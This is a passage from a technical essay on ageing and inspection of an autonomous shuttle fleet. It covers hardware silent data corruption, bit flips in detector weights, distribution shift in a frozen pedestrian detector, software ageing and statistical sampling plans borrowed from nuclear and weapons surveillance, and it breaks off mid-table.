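Interruptions are probably only a small part of the problem. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how calculations were checked during training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In 35 million GPU-hours, the checks found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three incidents caused a visible failure.

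If the shuttles average 20 mph, the fleet runs for 2 million hours a year. If each shuttle has one such processor and incidents occur at ByteDance's rate, the operator would have about one incident a year and would probably not notice it. This estimate is rough because vehicle computers differ from data-centre GPUs in design, load and temperature.

### Evidence that the faults come with age

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught 25% of the company's confirmed cases. Another 25% were found within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% after around a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, its error rate typically rose. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use puts electrical stress on the circuits and gradually changes their resistance.

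The dates mark when somebody found each fault, which may be long after it began. Some of the GPUs made errors in only about one replay in 100 million, and a fault that rare could have been present since manufacture. The rising error rates are better evidence of ageing. But Lei and colleagues found 13 of their 18 incidents in the first half of the deployment and attribute the decline to the removal of faulty GPUs. This suggests that most of the faults were there at the start rather than developing steadily over time. Both studies come from the same company, and the record of failure ages stops after about a year, so the operator cannot tell from either what to expect in a shuttle's fifth year.

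Inspectors have no outward sign that a GPU is faulty. Zheng and colleagues found that clock speeds, temperatures and memory error counts looked the same on faulty and healthy GPUs, and that standard synthetic tests missed over 60% of the faulty ones. Lei and colleagues repeated the same matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU and saw three different wrong answers: a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, and infinity. Another GPU passed every offline test right after a restart, but its fault came back a month later.

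Data-centre operators therefore test repeatedly instead of trying to predict which device will fail. Meta (2022) found that short tests run alongside normal work caught 70% of its fleet's corruptions within 15 days, while tests during maintenance could take about six months to find the same ones. But only the maintenance tests found the remaining 30%, so the company recommends using both.

### What wrong calculations do to a neural network

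Neural networks can tolerate many small errors. When Zheng and colleagues altered 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, the loss at first differed by less than 5% from that of an unaltered run, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* found that, on hardware with real faults, the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

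This tolerance makes the faults harder to find. Zheng and colleagues also describe runs in which a faulty GPU made the loss jump and corrupted the saved weights. If engineers unknowingly released a detector with such weights, a random hardware failure in one data centre would become a systematic fault in all 1,000 shuttles.

A fault in a shuttle's own processor affects only that shuttle, but may last as long as the processor is in service. All the incidents Lei and colleagues confirmed came from lasting faults that recurred on the same GPU. The check in the shuttle's table of assumptions, which compares the detector's current outputs on stored images with its outputs at release, can expose such a fault, but only if one of the images triggers it.

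### Bit flips in the weights

While the detector runs, its weights are in memory, where radiation or low voltage can flip a bit. This is not wear, but the bit stays wrong until the computer reloads the weights. A checksum of the stored file will not detect the error, because the file has not changed.

Many computers protect memory with an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits alongside the data. The usual kind can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two, but not correct both. Lei and colleagues, however, found a single flipped bit in GPU memory that did not trigger this protection. The code also does not check the computer's arithmetic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in a GPU's circuits in which most bit-flip errors in the results changed more than one bit.

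The effect of a flip depends on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a weight as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. In the standard 32-bit format, a weight of 0.5 becomes −0.5 if the sign bit flips and 0.50000006 if the last bit of the fraction flips. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a simulated car in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They flipped two bits at a time in the neural network of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Flipping pairs in randomly chosen weights caused no collisions, and the car left its lane in 1% of runs, the same as without any fault. They then searched the 100 most influential weights for the most harmful pairs. With those pairs, 21.5% of runs ended in a forward collision and 59% in a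 side collision. Triggering the flips at the most dangerous moment raised these rates only slightly, to 24.5% and 61%.

The number of damaged bits was the same in both cases, so that number alone is a poor measure of the danger. However, the comparison overstates how much the weights' location matters, because the random trials flipped only sign bits, while the search could also choose exponent bits. It also doesn't show how often a natural flip would be dangerous, because Zhao and colleagues searched for the worst pairs among more than 53 billion possibilities.

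### How far visible damage predicts failure

Visible damage predicts failure well when the quantity an inspector measures also governs how the damage grows. Crack length governs how a crack grows, so a single measurement and a known stress give a usable estimate of the remaining life. But if the length or stress is slightly wrong, the true life can be a third shorter than estimated.

The visible extent of damage to cameras and radars is a weak guide, so an inspector should measure what the layer does to the signal, for example by checking the contrast of fine lines on a test chart. The operator could record that contrast at every depot visit to build a growth curve for its own fleet and climate. It would still need to establish how much contrast loss the detector can tolerate. Vehicles 1, 2 and 3 reacted differently to the same panels, so a limit from one model may not suit another, and a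 software update could change the limit even on the same shuttle.

A failing processor has no visible damage to measure. With enough failure records, the operator could forecast how many of its 1,000 computers will go wrong in a year, but not which ones. Replacing them all at a fixed age would help only if the faults come mainly from wear, and the data-centre records are too short to show what that age should be.

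## Whether a learned component degrades

Nothing in the shuttles' pedestrian detector corresponds to a lengthening crack, because its weights are frozen. The fleet's miss rate can still rise, since it is an average over everyone the shuttles meet:

R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

Each p is the share of encounters that involve one kind of person, such as an adult on foot in daylight. Each m is the share of those encounters in which the detector misses the person. Freezing the weights fixes the output for every possible image, but how often each kind of person appears, what the people look like, and which answers count as right can still change.

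### Changes around a frozen network

Researchers have a name for each of these changes. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) defines them using X for the input, here an image, and Y for the right answer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Canopy scooters and a fashion for large hoods are examples. A scratched lens has a similar effect because it changes the images but not who is on the road.

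Label shift is a change in P(Y), how often each correct answer occurs. If the answers include the kind of road user, a rise in the share of wheelchair users is label shift. It can raise the miss rate even when no new kind of road user appears. In the earlier example, wheelchair users at dusk made up 1 encounter in 1,000 but half of all misses. If the operator adds a stop outside a rehabilitation clinic and their share triples, the overall miss rate rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, exactly the limit, although the detector handles every kind of person as well as it did at release.

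Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), which means the right answer for the same input has changed. For example, a city might lower the speed limit on streets without signs from 30 to 20 mph. A network that estimates the limit from the look of the street would then be wrong about pictures it used to get right. The pedestrian detector is less exposed to this, because a person in the road still counts as a person. But the inspectors could cause the same effect by deciding in year three that a child in a cargo bicycle counts separately.

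### A degradation model for the new scooter

Suppose tests show that the detector misses 5% of canopy riders, a milder case than the 50% assumed earlier, and still 1 in 10,000 of everybody else. If canopy riders make up a share s of encounters, the overall miss rate is

R(s) = 0.0001(1 − s) + 0.05s

Setting R to the limit of 0.0002 gives s = 0.0001/0.0499, or about 0.2%. The miss rate therefore doubles when only about 2 in every 1,000 encounters are with canopy riders, who then account for half of all misses. The share needed to reach the limit would be about 1% if the detector missed 1% of canopy riders, and 0.02% if it missed half.

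To forecast from this, the operator needs to know how s grows. Suppose canopy riders make up 0.01% of encounters at the start of year four and their share then doubles every four months.

| Months into year four and beyond | Canopy riders' share of encounters | Misses per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.05 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.08% | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.32% | 2.6 |
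| 24 | 0.64% | 4.2 |

The rate crosses the limit after about 17 months. As with the fatigue crack, most of the damage comes late. An engineer who drew a straight line through the values for months 0 and 8 would expect the rate to stay within the limit for another 43 months, but it does so for only about nine.

The resemblance to the crack is only arithmetical. Engineers can measure the constants in Paris's law on a few samples of an alloy and use them for the next panel of the same alloy. The doubling time of a scooter's popularity depends on its price, hire companies and local law, so the operator could learn little from it about the next new vehicle. The growth also has to stop at some point. If canopy scooters level off at 0.1% of encounters, the miss rate settles at 1.5 in 10,000 and never reaches the limit. Nobody can know the 5% figure without testing the detector on canopy riders.

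Ordinary electric scooters have already caused difficulties of this kind. *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (2021) added a second network to an existing object detector, trained to tell scooter riders from other pedestrians. Over 90% of the riders the system reported were real (precision), and it found over 90% of the riders present (recall). It was less reliable for riders who were far away and facing away from the camera, because their bodies hid the scooter. *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (2022) addressed riders partly hidden by cars or street furniture. Researchers were still publishing dedicated image collections in 2026, such as *MicroVision*.

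The 2021 design also points to an error that the miss rate does not count. A detector may detect a scooter rider but classify them as a pedestrian. The shuttle may then expect someone travelling at 15 mph to move at walking pace.

### Changes that happen overnight

Some changes happen suddenly. Suppose a city issues new uniforms to its road workers on a Monday, road workers make up 0.5% of encounters, and the detector misses 5% of them in the new colours. The overall miss rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 on Sunday to about 3.5 in 10,000 on Monday. No record of earlier miss rates, however long, would have predicted the rise.

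The operator can also find out about a new uniform in advance, because somebody chose it, ordered it and set the date. Similarly, an authority normally has to publish a new road sign before anyone puts it up. An arrangement with the city to hear of such changes, and to borrow a few of the uniforms for a test, would be more useful than a growth curve. Nobody announces gradual changes, such as a fashion for canopy scooters, so the operator has to track them by counting how often the new objects appear.

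### Parnas on software ageing

Engineers discussed ageing in software long before neural networks were common in vehicles. *Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) attributes it to two causes. The first is "lack of movement", in which the owners fail to modify a product as needs change. A program Parnas built in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want it because users now expect more. The second is "ignorant surgery", in which people who do not understand the original design modify the program and damage its structure.

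Lack of movement fits the canopy scooters fairly well, since the detector stayed the same while the world around it changed. But Parnas's old program still met its original requirements, and its users could see that it was out of date. The detector fails to meet its original requirement, to report people, and the shuttle's log contains no sign of a rider the detector missed entirely.

Ignorant surgery describes learned components less well. Parnas assumes that the original designer had a simple concept that later programmers fail to grasp, but no engineer ever had such a concept of the detector's weights. His main precaution, confining each likely change to a small part of the code, is hard to apply to a network because ordinary retraining may alter any of the weights. A network can also lose old abilities as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Temporal quality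 degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the risks of automatic retraining and reports that high-risk fields such as healthcare have preferred to avoid such retraining.

Suppose canopy riders have reached 0.2% of encounters and the manufacturer retrains the detector on pictures of them. The retrained detector misses 0.1% of canopy riders, but it misses 12% of wheelchair users at dusk, up from 5%. The overall miss rate falls from 2.0 to 1.7 in 10,000, so a test that reported only the average would show an improvement even though the risk to one group more than doubled. Unlike Parnas's programmers, the manufacturer can rerun the whole release test on the new weights. That helps only if the test gives separate results for small groups, and whoever approves the new version has to ask for them.

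Parnas also describes a fault that people confuse with ageing. A program may fail to release memory it no longer needs, so the computer gradually slows down. If a program on the shuttle had this fault, the detector might report people correctly but too late, which counts as a miss. The detector's results would get worse over days or weeks and recover after a restart, so an inspector who tested only freshly started shuttles would not find the fault.

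### Components that keep learning in service

Some researchers prefer to let the network adapt to changes in its surroundings. In test-time adaptation, a network keeps updating its weights while it operates, without human-labelled images. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) proposes this for networks that turn camera images directly into a driving plan. The method adjusts the weights to make perception less uncertain and successive plans more consistent.

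A network can meet both of these goals and still be wrong. For example, it might confidently and consistently classify a canopy scooter as a parked cart across many frames. Without labels, nothing in the adjustment itself would correct the error.

Designers can limit how far the adaptation goes. *Thermal-Det* (2026) describes an object detector for heat-sensing cameras. The detector adapts during use, with a penalty for drifting. On one standard set of images, its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for detecting and locating objects, was 0.259 with a light penalty and 0.226 with one 20 times heavier. With no penalty, adaptation made the detector generalise less well. Designers therefore have to choose how heavy to make the penalty, and a choice that suits one set of images may not suit a particular city's streets.

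Adaptation would make the detector much harder to inspect than the frozen version. Its checksum would never match that of the approved file. The 1,000 shuttles would gradually end up with 1,000 different detectors, so testing one would reveal less about the others, and any result would apply only to weights that might have changed a week later. However, a mistake learned in service might stay in one shuttle instead of affecting the whole fleet.

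A system can change even when its weights are frozen. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a simulated robot with a frozen learned control policy and a saved memory that it carried from one trial to the next. Over 100 trials per task, it succeeded 61% of the time, but it was doing poorly by the end. In 50 separate trials that began with the saved memory, it succeeded only 6% of the time. The memory may have caused the decline, but the researchers ran the experiment only once for each task, and the separate trials may have been harder. A shuttle operator should still ask whether any part of the software accumulates data, and include that part in the inspection.

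### How often forecasting models worsen

Vela and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how often models decline. They paired four common types of model, one of them a small neural network, with 32 sets of dated records: weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital facilities, delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares. They simulated deployment 20,000 times. Each time, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time, and divided its error on the later data by its error at the time of training.

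The models got worse in 91% of the 128 pairings. Some declined gradually, with errors growing at most linearly. Some stayed accurate for a year or so and then failed abruptly. In others, the typical error hardly changed but individual errors varied more. In a few, errors rose and fell on a yearly cycle, although the quantity being predicted had no visible seasonal pattern. Vela and colleagues had deliberately chosen records without abrupt changes, so a user watching the data would have had little reason for alarm.

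How a model degraded could not be predicted from the data. On the same weather records, a neural network broke down after a year, while a simple linear model remained accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data, which can trigger it but not fully explain it.

That conclusion goes a little too far. A frozen model's expected error depends only on the model and on the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, so it can't change unless that distribution does. Something in the data must have changed, even if no chart made it obvious. The experiment does show that two models can be equally good at release and respond very differently to the same change. A service record for one version of the shuttle's detector may therefore be a poor guide to the next version, even on the same streets.

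None of the 128 pairings involved a camera. The 91% figure also depends on which records were chosen, and these included share prices, which are notoriously hard to predict. It is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a pedestrian detector will degrade.

### Portraits, satellites and hospital reports

Holzinger and Colletti tested networks on data closer to what a detector processes. One of their three collections contained 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which the networks had to sort by sex. The other two contained product reviews and summaries of scientific papers. The researchers trained each network on everything up to a certain date, tested it on every period before and after, and arranged the scores in a grid.

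The networks that relied on small, distinctive details were the most accurate on material from their own period but declined fastest, because such details tend to change over time. Other networks used a fixed image or text encoder, trained beforehand on a large general collection, and fitted only a small final part to the task. These were less accurate at first but declined more gradually. A manufacturer that picks the detector with the lowest miss rate at release may therefore get one that loses accuracy quickly. If it has several years of recordings, it can measure the decline in a similar way before release, by training on the oldest year and testing on each later one.

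*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) measures how long models last on FMoW, a collection of satellite images labelled by what is on the ground. A model trained on images up to a given year kept an acceptable score for about five years on average, and a statistically significant decline appeared after about six. Some models had not declined by the end of the available period, which the calculation counts as the end of their life, so the true averages may be longer. The method that was most accurate at the start was again not the one that lasted best. The five-year average can't be applied to the shuttle fleet, which happens to be five years old, because buildings change more slowly than the vehicles people ride.

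*Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* trained language models on hospital radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022, in overlapping 90-day windows. Over those years the patients' ages, the share with fractures, the length of the reports and the scanner software all changed. The smallest model, trained in the standard way, had an average F1 score (which both missed fractures and false alarms lower) of 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100 between windows, so one 90-day check could easily have given 0.52 and another 0.71. A larger model averaged 0.871, with a standard deviation of 0.062. An inspector who compared only two windows might mistake such fluctuation for a trend, or miss a trend within it.

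### Detectors and robots

Published measurements of one unchanged driving detector over years of service are hard to find, perhaps because manufacturers replace their detectors too often. The nearest substitute is a competition that used thermal video from a fixed camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, described in *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023). Teams trained detectors for people, bicycles, motorcycles and other vehicles on footage from February and submitted results for eight other months.

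The table shows mean average precision (the precision score averaged over the four kinds of object) for detectors trained on data from all of February.

| | Jan | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' standard detector | 0.307 | 0.285 | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.194 | 0.183 |
| Winning team | 0.414 | 0.373 | 0.341 | 0.303 | 0.293 | 0.257 | 0.311 | 0.478 |

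The standard detector's score in July was less than half its score in January. The winning detector's score also fell until July, but it was highest in September. Worn parts such as brake pads do not recover in this way. An operator who compared a winter release test with a summer inspection could find a serious decline that was partly gone two months later. Comparing the same month in different years would be safer. Temperature alone cannot explain the recovery, because September in Denmark is warmer than March, when the winning detector's score was lower, at 0.373. The mix of people and vehicles on the harbour front may also have differed.

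Johansen and colleagues call this concept drift. It is mostly covariate shift by Holzinger and Colletti's definitions, because a person on the quay in July should still be classified as a person. The terminology is not settled, so an operator's documents should describe the change as well as name it.

More varied training data helped. The standard detector scored 0.044 in September when its training footage came from a single February day, and 0.183 when it came from the whole month. But extending the footage from a week to a month added much less than extending it from a day to a week, and the runner-up used only a week of footage even in the month-long category. Johansen, Parola and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge*, still found failures that depended on the month among newer detectors in a later contest. That contest used a larger version of the same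 collection, with over a million frames from nine months.

Driving studies more often compare a component's performance on two sets of images than at two points in time. In *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a widely used type of detector identified road signs with 99.0% accuracy on a standard set and 81.3% on a set representing changed conditions. The errors included misread speed limits. These results suggest how much accuracy a detector might lose but not how quickly, since nobody knows how many years real roads would take to resemble the second set, or whether they ever would.

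Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, make the comparison more systematic. They add haze and blur to pictures of road signs in measured steps and record a network's accuracy at each combination. A manufacturer can use this method before release to plot accuracy against the severity of the condition. As with the tests of the sandblasted and shellacked camera covers, engineers learn how much a given change reduces performance, but not when it will occur.

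It would also help to know how much results change when the machine ages but its surroundings stay the same. The test stations described in *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) could measure this, although researchers built them to compare control networks with little human help. At each station, a robot arm works with a drawer, a sink or a cloth. A separate network classifies each attempt as a success or failure, and the station then resets the scene. A station can run about 500 attempts in 24 hours, with about three human interventions. An engineer could separate wear in the robot from changes in its surroundings by repeating the same test of a frozen network there every few months.

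### Mismatch or degradation

Parnas opens his paper by imagining a critic who objects that software is mathematics and mathematics does not decay, so a program that is wrong in 100 years must have been wrong when somebody wrote it. The same argument applies to the detector. If a canopy scooter had crossed a shuttle's path on the first day of service, the detector would have been just as likely to miss its rider. The fault was in every copy from the start, and "degradation" is a misleading word for a mismatch that nobody had yet encountered.

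Parnas calls the objection "true but not really relevant", and for a safety argument he is right. The operator claimed that the shuttles would miss at most 2 people in 10,000 on their routes, not that the weights would stay the same. Once the people on those routes no longer resemble the people in the release test, the argument does not support that claim, whether we say that the detector got worse or that the street changed. Vardal and colleagues take the same position when they propose monitors for changes in a machine or its surroundings that invalidate the safety case.

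The critic has a point about maintenance, though. A new shuttle has the same detector as one with 200,000 miles on it, so neither retiring the old shuttles nor reinstalling the approved file would help canopy riders. A manufacturer can also find some mismatches before release by building a few odd-looking vehicles and testing the detector on them.

The operator therefore has no wear rate to put in the manual for premise 2, but it can use a share of encounters instead. In the scooter model, when canopy riders make up 0.1% of encounters, their share is one doubling, or four months, away from the limit. That may be enough time to test a new detector if work starts at once, which requires somebody to notice a kind of rider who appears in one encounter in 1,000.

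## Sampling plans for vehicles and for situations

Premise 3 of the inspection argument is that the sample, such as the 50 shuttles whose brake pads the mechanics measure, represents the population. How far the operator can rely on this premise depends on how many pads the mechanics measured, how they chose them and how many were too thin. A sampling plan sets in advance how many items to examine and how many defects to tolerate before rejecting the whole lot. Fahey's *DUNE Sampling Plan*, a procedure for a physics experiment, defines a lot as a definite amount of a product, material or service, collected together. Unlike the shuttles' brake pads, the pedestrian detector does not easily fit this definition.

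### The zero-defect formula

The simplest plan accepts a lot only if the sample contains no defects at all. Suppose a share p of a large lot is defective and an inspector draws n items at random. Each item is good with probability 1 − p, so all n are good with probability (1 − p)^n. The inspector wants a bad lot to have only a small chance of passing, at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

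(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 90% confidence that at most 10% of the lot is defective, n = ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 = 21.9, so the inspector needs 22 items. For 95% confidence, the formula gives 28.4, so the inspector needs 29. The same number applies to trials of inspection methods, where finding 29 out of 29 flaws shows with 95% confidence that the method finds at least 90% of flaws.

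The formula does not include the size of the lot, so a random sample of 22 gives as much information about 100,000 items as about 1,000. A somewhat smaller sample is enough for a small lot, because each good item the inspector removes raises the share of defective items among the rest.

The required sample size depends strongly on the share of defective items the inspector will tolerate. At 95% confidence, the inspector needs 29 items for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If technicians check 29 shuttles from a fleet of 1,000 and find every camera sharp, up to 100 shuttles in the fleet could still have a blurred one. Lowering that limit to 10 shuttles would take a sample of 258, after allowing for the size of the fleet. Since a camera check takes minutes, the operator might as well check every shuttle. Sampling makes more sense for checks that are expensive or destroy the part,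 such as cutting a camera open to examine its seals.

### Good lots that fail

A zero-defect plan protects against bad lots but can also reject many good ones. Engineers show both effects with an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance that a plan accepts a lot against the share of the lot that is defective. The table gives points on three such curves.

| Share defective | 22 items, no defects allowed | 29 items, no defects allowed | Double plan, 34 + 34 items |
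|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 75% | over 99% |
| 2% | 64% | 56% | 95% |
| 5% | 32% | 23% | 57% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The last column comes from *Double Sampling Plan* (1991), part of a United States Department of Defense manual. For lots of 401 to 10,000 items, the inspector examines 34. The lot passes if none is defective and fails if four or more are. If one, two or three are defective, the inspector examines another 34, and the lot passes if the two samples together contain three or fewer defective items.

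The double plan and the 22-item plan give nearly the same protection against a lot that is 10% defective. But a lot that is only 2% defective fails the 22-item plan 36% of the time and the double plan about 5% of the time. The double plan requires more work, since the inspector examines about 51 items on average when a lot is 2% defective.

Adding the counts together is essential because an operator who discarded each failed sample and drew a new one could eventually get almost any lot accepted. With the 29-item plan, a lot that is 10% defective has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt but a 21% chance of passing at least once in five.

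### Two plans from nuclear plants

American nuclear plants use sampling to check equipment that has been in place for decades. Before a reactor starts its second period of extended operation, its operator inspects selected components once to confirm that measures such as water chemistry control have limited ageing. *XI.M32 (NUREG-2191 R0)*, from the power industry's research institute, EPRI, reproduces the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules for these inspections. The operator divides components into populations with the same material, environment and ageing effect, and inspects 20% of each population, up to 25 components per reactor unit.

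If the 25 had been chosen at random and all passed, the operator would have 93% confidence that at most 10% of the population was defective. Sampling a fixed percentage gives less assurance when the population is small. In a population of 50 with five defective components, a random 20% sample has only a 69% chance of including at least one of them.

Where practical, engineers choose the components most likely to have aged, because of long service or severe conditions, rather than sampling at random. This finds more defects if they understand what causes the ageing, and fewer if they are wrong about it. They may also count an inspection in a severe environment towards the sample for a milder one, if the material and ageing effect are the same.

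When a component fails, the operator inspects at least five more, or 20% of the population, whichever is less. These extra inspections are not needed if the operator corrects the cause by repairing or replacing every component of that material in that environment. At a site with several reactors, they must include all the units with the same combination of material and environment. Inspecting five more is a weak statistical check, because if 10% of the remaining components were defective, it would miss all the defective ones 59% of the time. The rules also require an analysis of how far the problem extends if another component fails, and periodic inspections from then on if a result fails the criteria.

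These numbers are from the original guidance. NRC's *Technical Bases for Changes in the Subsequent License Renewal Guidance Documents* accompanies a later revision.

The second plan concerns snubbers, which let a pipe move slowly as it warms up but hold it rigid in an earthquake. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, technicians test a sample of them. After a failure in the sample, they tested another 10% of the remaining snubbers in the subgroup (Krich, 2011, *Response to NRC Request for Additional Information*). If a sudden event in a pipe system had caused the failure, they also tested every snubber on that system that the event could have affected. If the cause was a generic manufacturing defect, they also tested every snubber of that type.

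The extra 10% covers the possibility that failures are more common than the first sample suggested. Under the other rules, inspectors use the failure itself to decide where to look next. Damage from local heat is little evidence of a problem with snubbers in cool rooms, but an assembly error is a reason to suspect everything from the same maker.

A utility also has reasons to avoid failing a good group. In *Review of a Draft on Snubber's Technical Specification Visual Inspection*, Bournia (1981) forwarded to NRC colleagues a plan that Commonwealth Edison had proposed for its LaSalle plant. The company pointed out that testing a whole group by mistake would keep the plant out of service and expose workers to radiation. Its plan treated a group with 5% defective as good and one with 10% defective as bad, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. The test was sequential, so the number of snubbers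 tested depended on the results so far. It required at least 55 if none failed, and about 14 more for each failure.

### Eleven weapons a year

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so it depends on inspecting a sample of its weapons. Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview*, from the early 2000s, describes drawing 11 weapons at random each year from each of nine types. Technicians typically took eight of the 11 apart for laboratory tests, and the military flew at least three without their nuclear payloads.

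The number 11 is half of the 22 derived above. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a guide from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calls the rule 90/90/2, meaning a 90% chance of including a defect that affects 10% of the weapons, within two years. The required sample is 11 for a population of 20 to 23 weapons, 19 for 103 to 145, and 22 for 532 or more. Sampling during production is stricter and is meant to catch a defect in 5% of the units, which requires a sample of up to 45. A Los Alamos engineer quoted in *Weapons surveillance* (Coggeshall, 2021) gave the same two-year goal, so it appears to have lasted.

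Raboin considers the "/2" misleading. A one-year sample of 11 weapons has only a 69% chance of including a defective one. If the laboratories examined nine weapons a year and extended the period to three years, they could report 94% for the 27 weapons, which looks like an improvement even though they would examine fewer each year. Raboin recommends reporting the yearly figure and a cumulative one for the weapon's whole life.

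Adding two years' samples together assumes that the defect was present throughout, which may not be true of a defect that comes with age. If it appeared at the start of the second year, the 11 weapons sampled in the first year could not have shown it, and the chance of including it falls back to 69%.

The percentages also assume that the tests take place. In their reports for 2006 to 2010, the directors of the weapons laboratories repeatedly expressed concern about how few surveillance tests were being done, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

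After an anomaly, the weapons programme relies more on investigation than on a fixed number of extra samples. According to Sandia Lab News, an engineer decides whether the anomaly could affect safety or reliability. If it could, a team looks for the cause, assesses the impact and recommends what to do about the rest of the stockpile.

### One detector in a thousand shuttles

All these plans assume that one item can be defective while another is good. An inspector can therefore draw 29 shuttles and apply the formula to their lenses, brackets and processors, but not to their weights, because a defect in one shuttle's weights would be present in all of them.

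Suppose technicians bring in 29 shuttles, confirm that the checksums match, and run each detector on the same 1,000 recorded images. If the processors work, all 29 produce identical outputs, so the inspector has tested 29 computers but only one detector. The formula multiplies 1 − p by itself because each draw is a new chance of meeting a defect. A fault left by training is in either all of the shuttles or none of them, so testing a second copy of the file adds no new chance of finding it.

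Nuclear plants have the same problem with the software in their digital controls. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system for engineering work, says the established defence is to use different designs, which the shuttle fleet lacks because all its vehicles share one design.

The detector's faults vary by situation. For example, it detects an adult crossing at noon but misses a wheelchair user at dusk. The population to sample is therefore the fleet's encounters, and the defect rate p is the miss rate.

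The item under inspection is now the encounter rather than the shuttle, but the number of shuttles sampled still matters. Shuttles have different lenses and drive different routes, so encounters from 1,000 shuttles represent the fleet better than the same number from ten.

Encounters are harder to treat as a lot than snubbers are, because nobody has a list of all encounters to draw from and they range from a crowded crossing in sunshine to one cyclist in fog. An EPRI guideline on accepting commercial parts for nuclear plants makes forming the lot a separate step, before choosing a sampling plan, and discusses how uniform a lot should be. For encounters, the operator has to define the population in words, for example all encounters on approved routes in the three months before the inspection.

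A sample of encounters measures the miss rate only for the period it came from. Similarly, under the nuclear rules, an operator may not rely on a one-time inspection if it expects the environment to change. Canopy scooters are such a change, so projecting the miss rate to next year requires a model of how the streets are changing.

The nuclear practice of using results from a severe environment to represent a milder one is also unsafe here. Humid air corrodes steel faster than dry air, but a detector that finds people in heavy rain may still miss them in low sun, so the operator needs evidence from each kind of condition.

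### How many encounters

The detector's limit is 2 misses in 10,000 encounters. For 95% confidence, the formula gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.9998, so the reviewers need 14,978 encounters without a miss.

A detector that still performs as it did at release, with 1 miss in 10,000, would pass this test only about 22% of the time. Otherwise, the operator would withdraw 1,000 shuttles over a detector well within its limit. To pass 95% of the time, the detector could miss only about 1 person in 290,000, a rate 29 times lower than at release.

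A lower confidence level requires fewer tests. Raboin reports that the weapons laboratories lowered the confidence level in their reliability calculations from 90% to 50%, which cut the number of failure-free tests needed to show 99.9% reliability from 2,301 to 693. At 50% confidence, the shuttle's reviewers would need only 3,466 encounters without a miss. But a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit would then pass half the time, so a reader who sees "at most 2 in 10,000" should also ask for the confidence level.

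The alternative is to allow some misses in a larger sample. To hold both risks at 5%, the reviewers need about 157,000 encounters and accept the detector if it misses no more than 22. A detector that misses 1 in 10,000 encounters would have about 16 misses and pass 95% of the time. One that misses 2 in 10,000 would have about 31 and pass 5% of the time. One that misses 1.5 in 10,000 would pass about 43% of the time.

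The reviewers need so many encounters because the release rate and the limit are both small and close together. If the limit were 10 in 10,000, they could distinguish it from the release rate with far fewer encounters. A manufacturer who wants cheap inspections therefore has a reason to release a detector that is much better than its limit.

The fleet has plenty of encounters to sample. The shuttles drive about 110,000 miles a day, so if there is one encounter per mile, they would have 157,000 in a day and a half. But it would be a mistake to take the whole sample from one period that short.

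### Encounters from the same trip

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, but encounters from one trip are not, because they share the same lens, streets, weather and light. If rain on the lens caused one miss, it may well cause another a mile later.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which a grouped sample must be larger to be as informative as an independent one. If reviewers take m encounters from each trip and the correlation between two encounters on the same trip is ρ, then

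design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a trip, from leaving the depot to returning, covers 50 miles and includes 50 encounters. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The reviewers then need about 1.7 million encounters instead of 157,000, and the number of misses they can accept rises in proportion, to about 237.

They can reduce the number by taking fewer encounters from each of more trips.

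| Encounters taken per trip | Design effect | Encounters to review | Trips needed |
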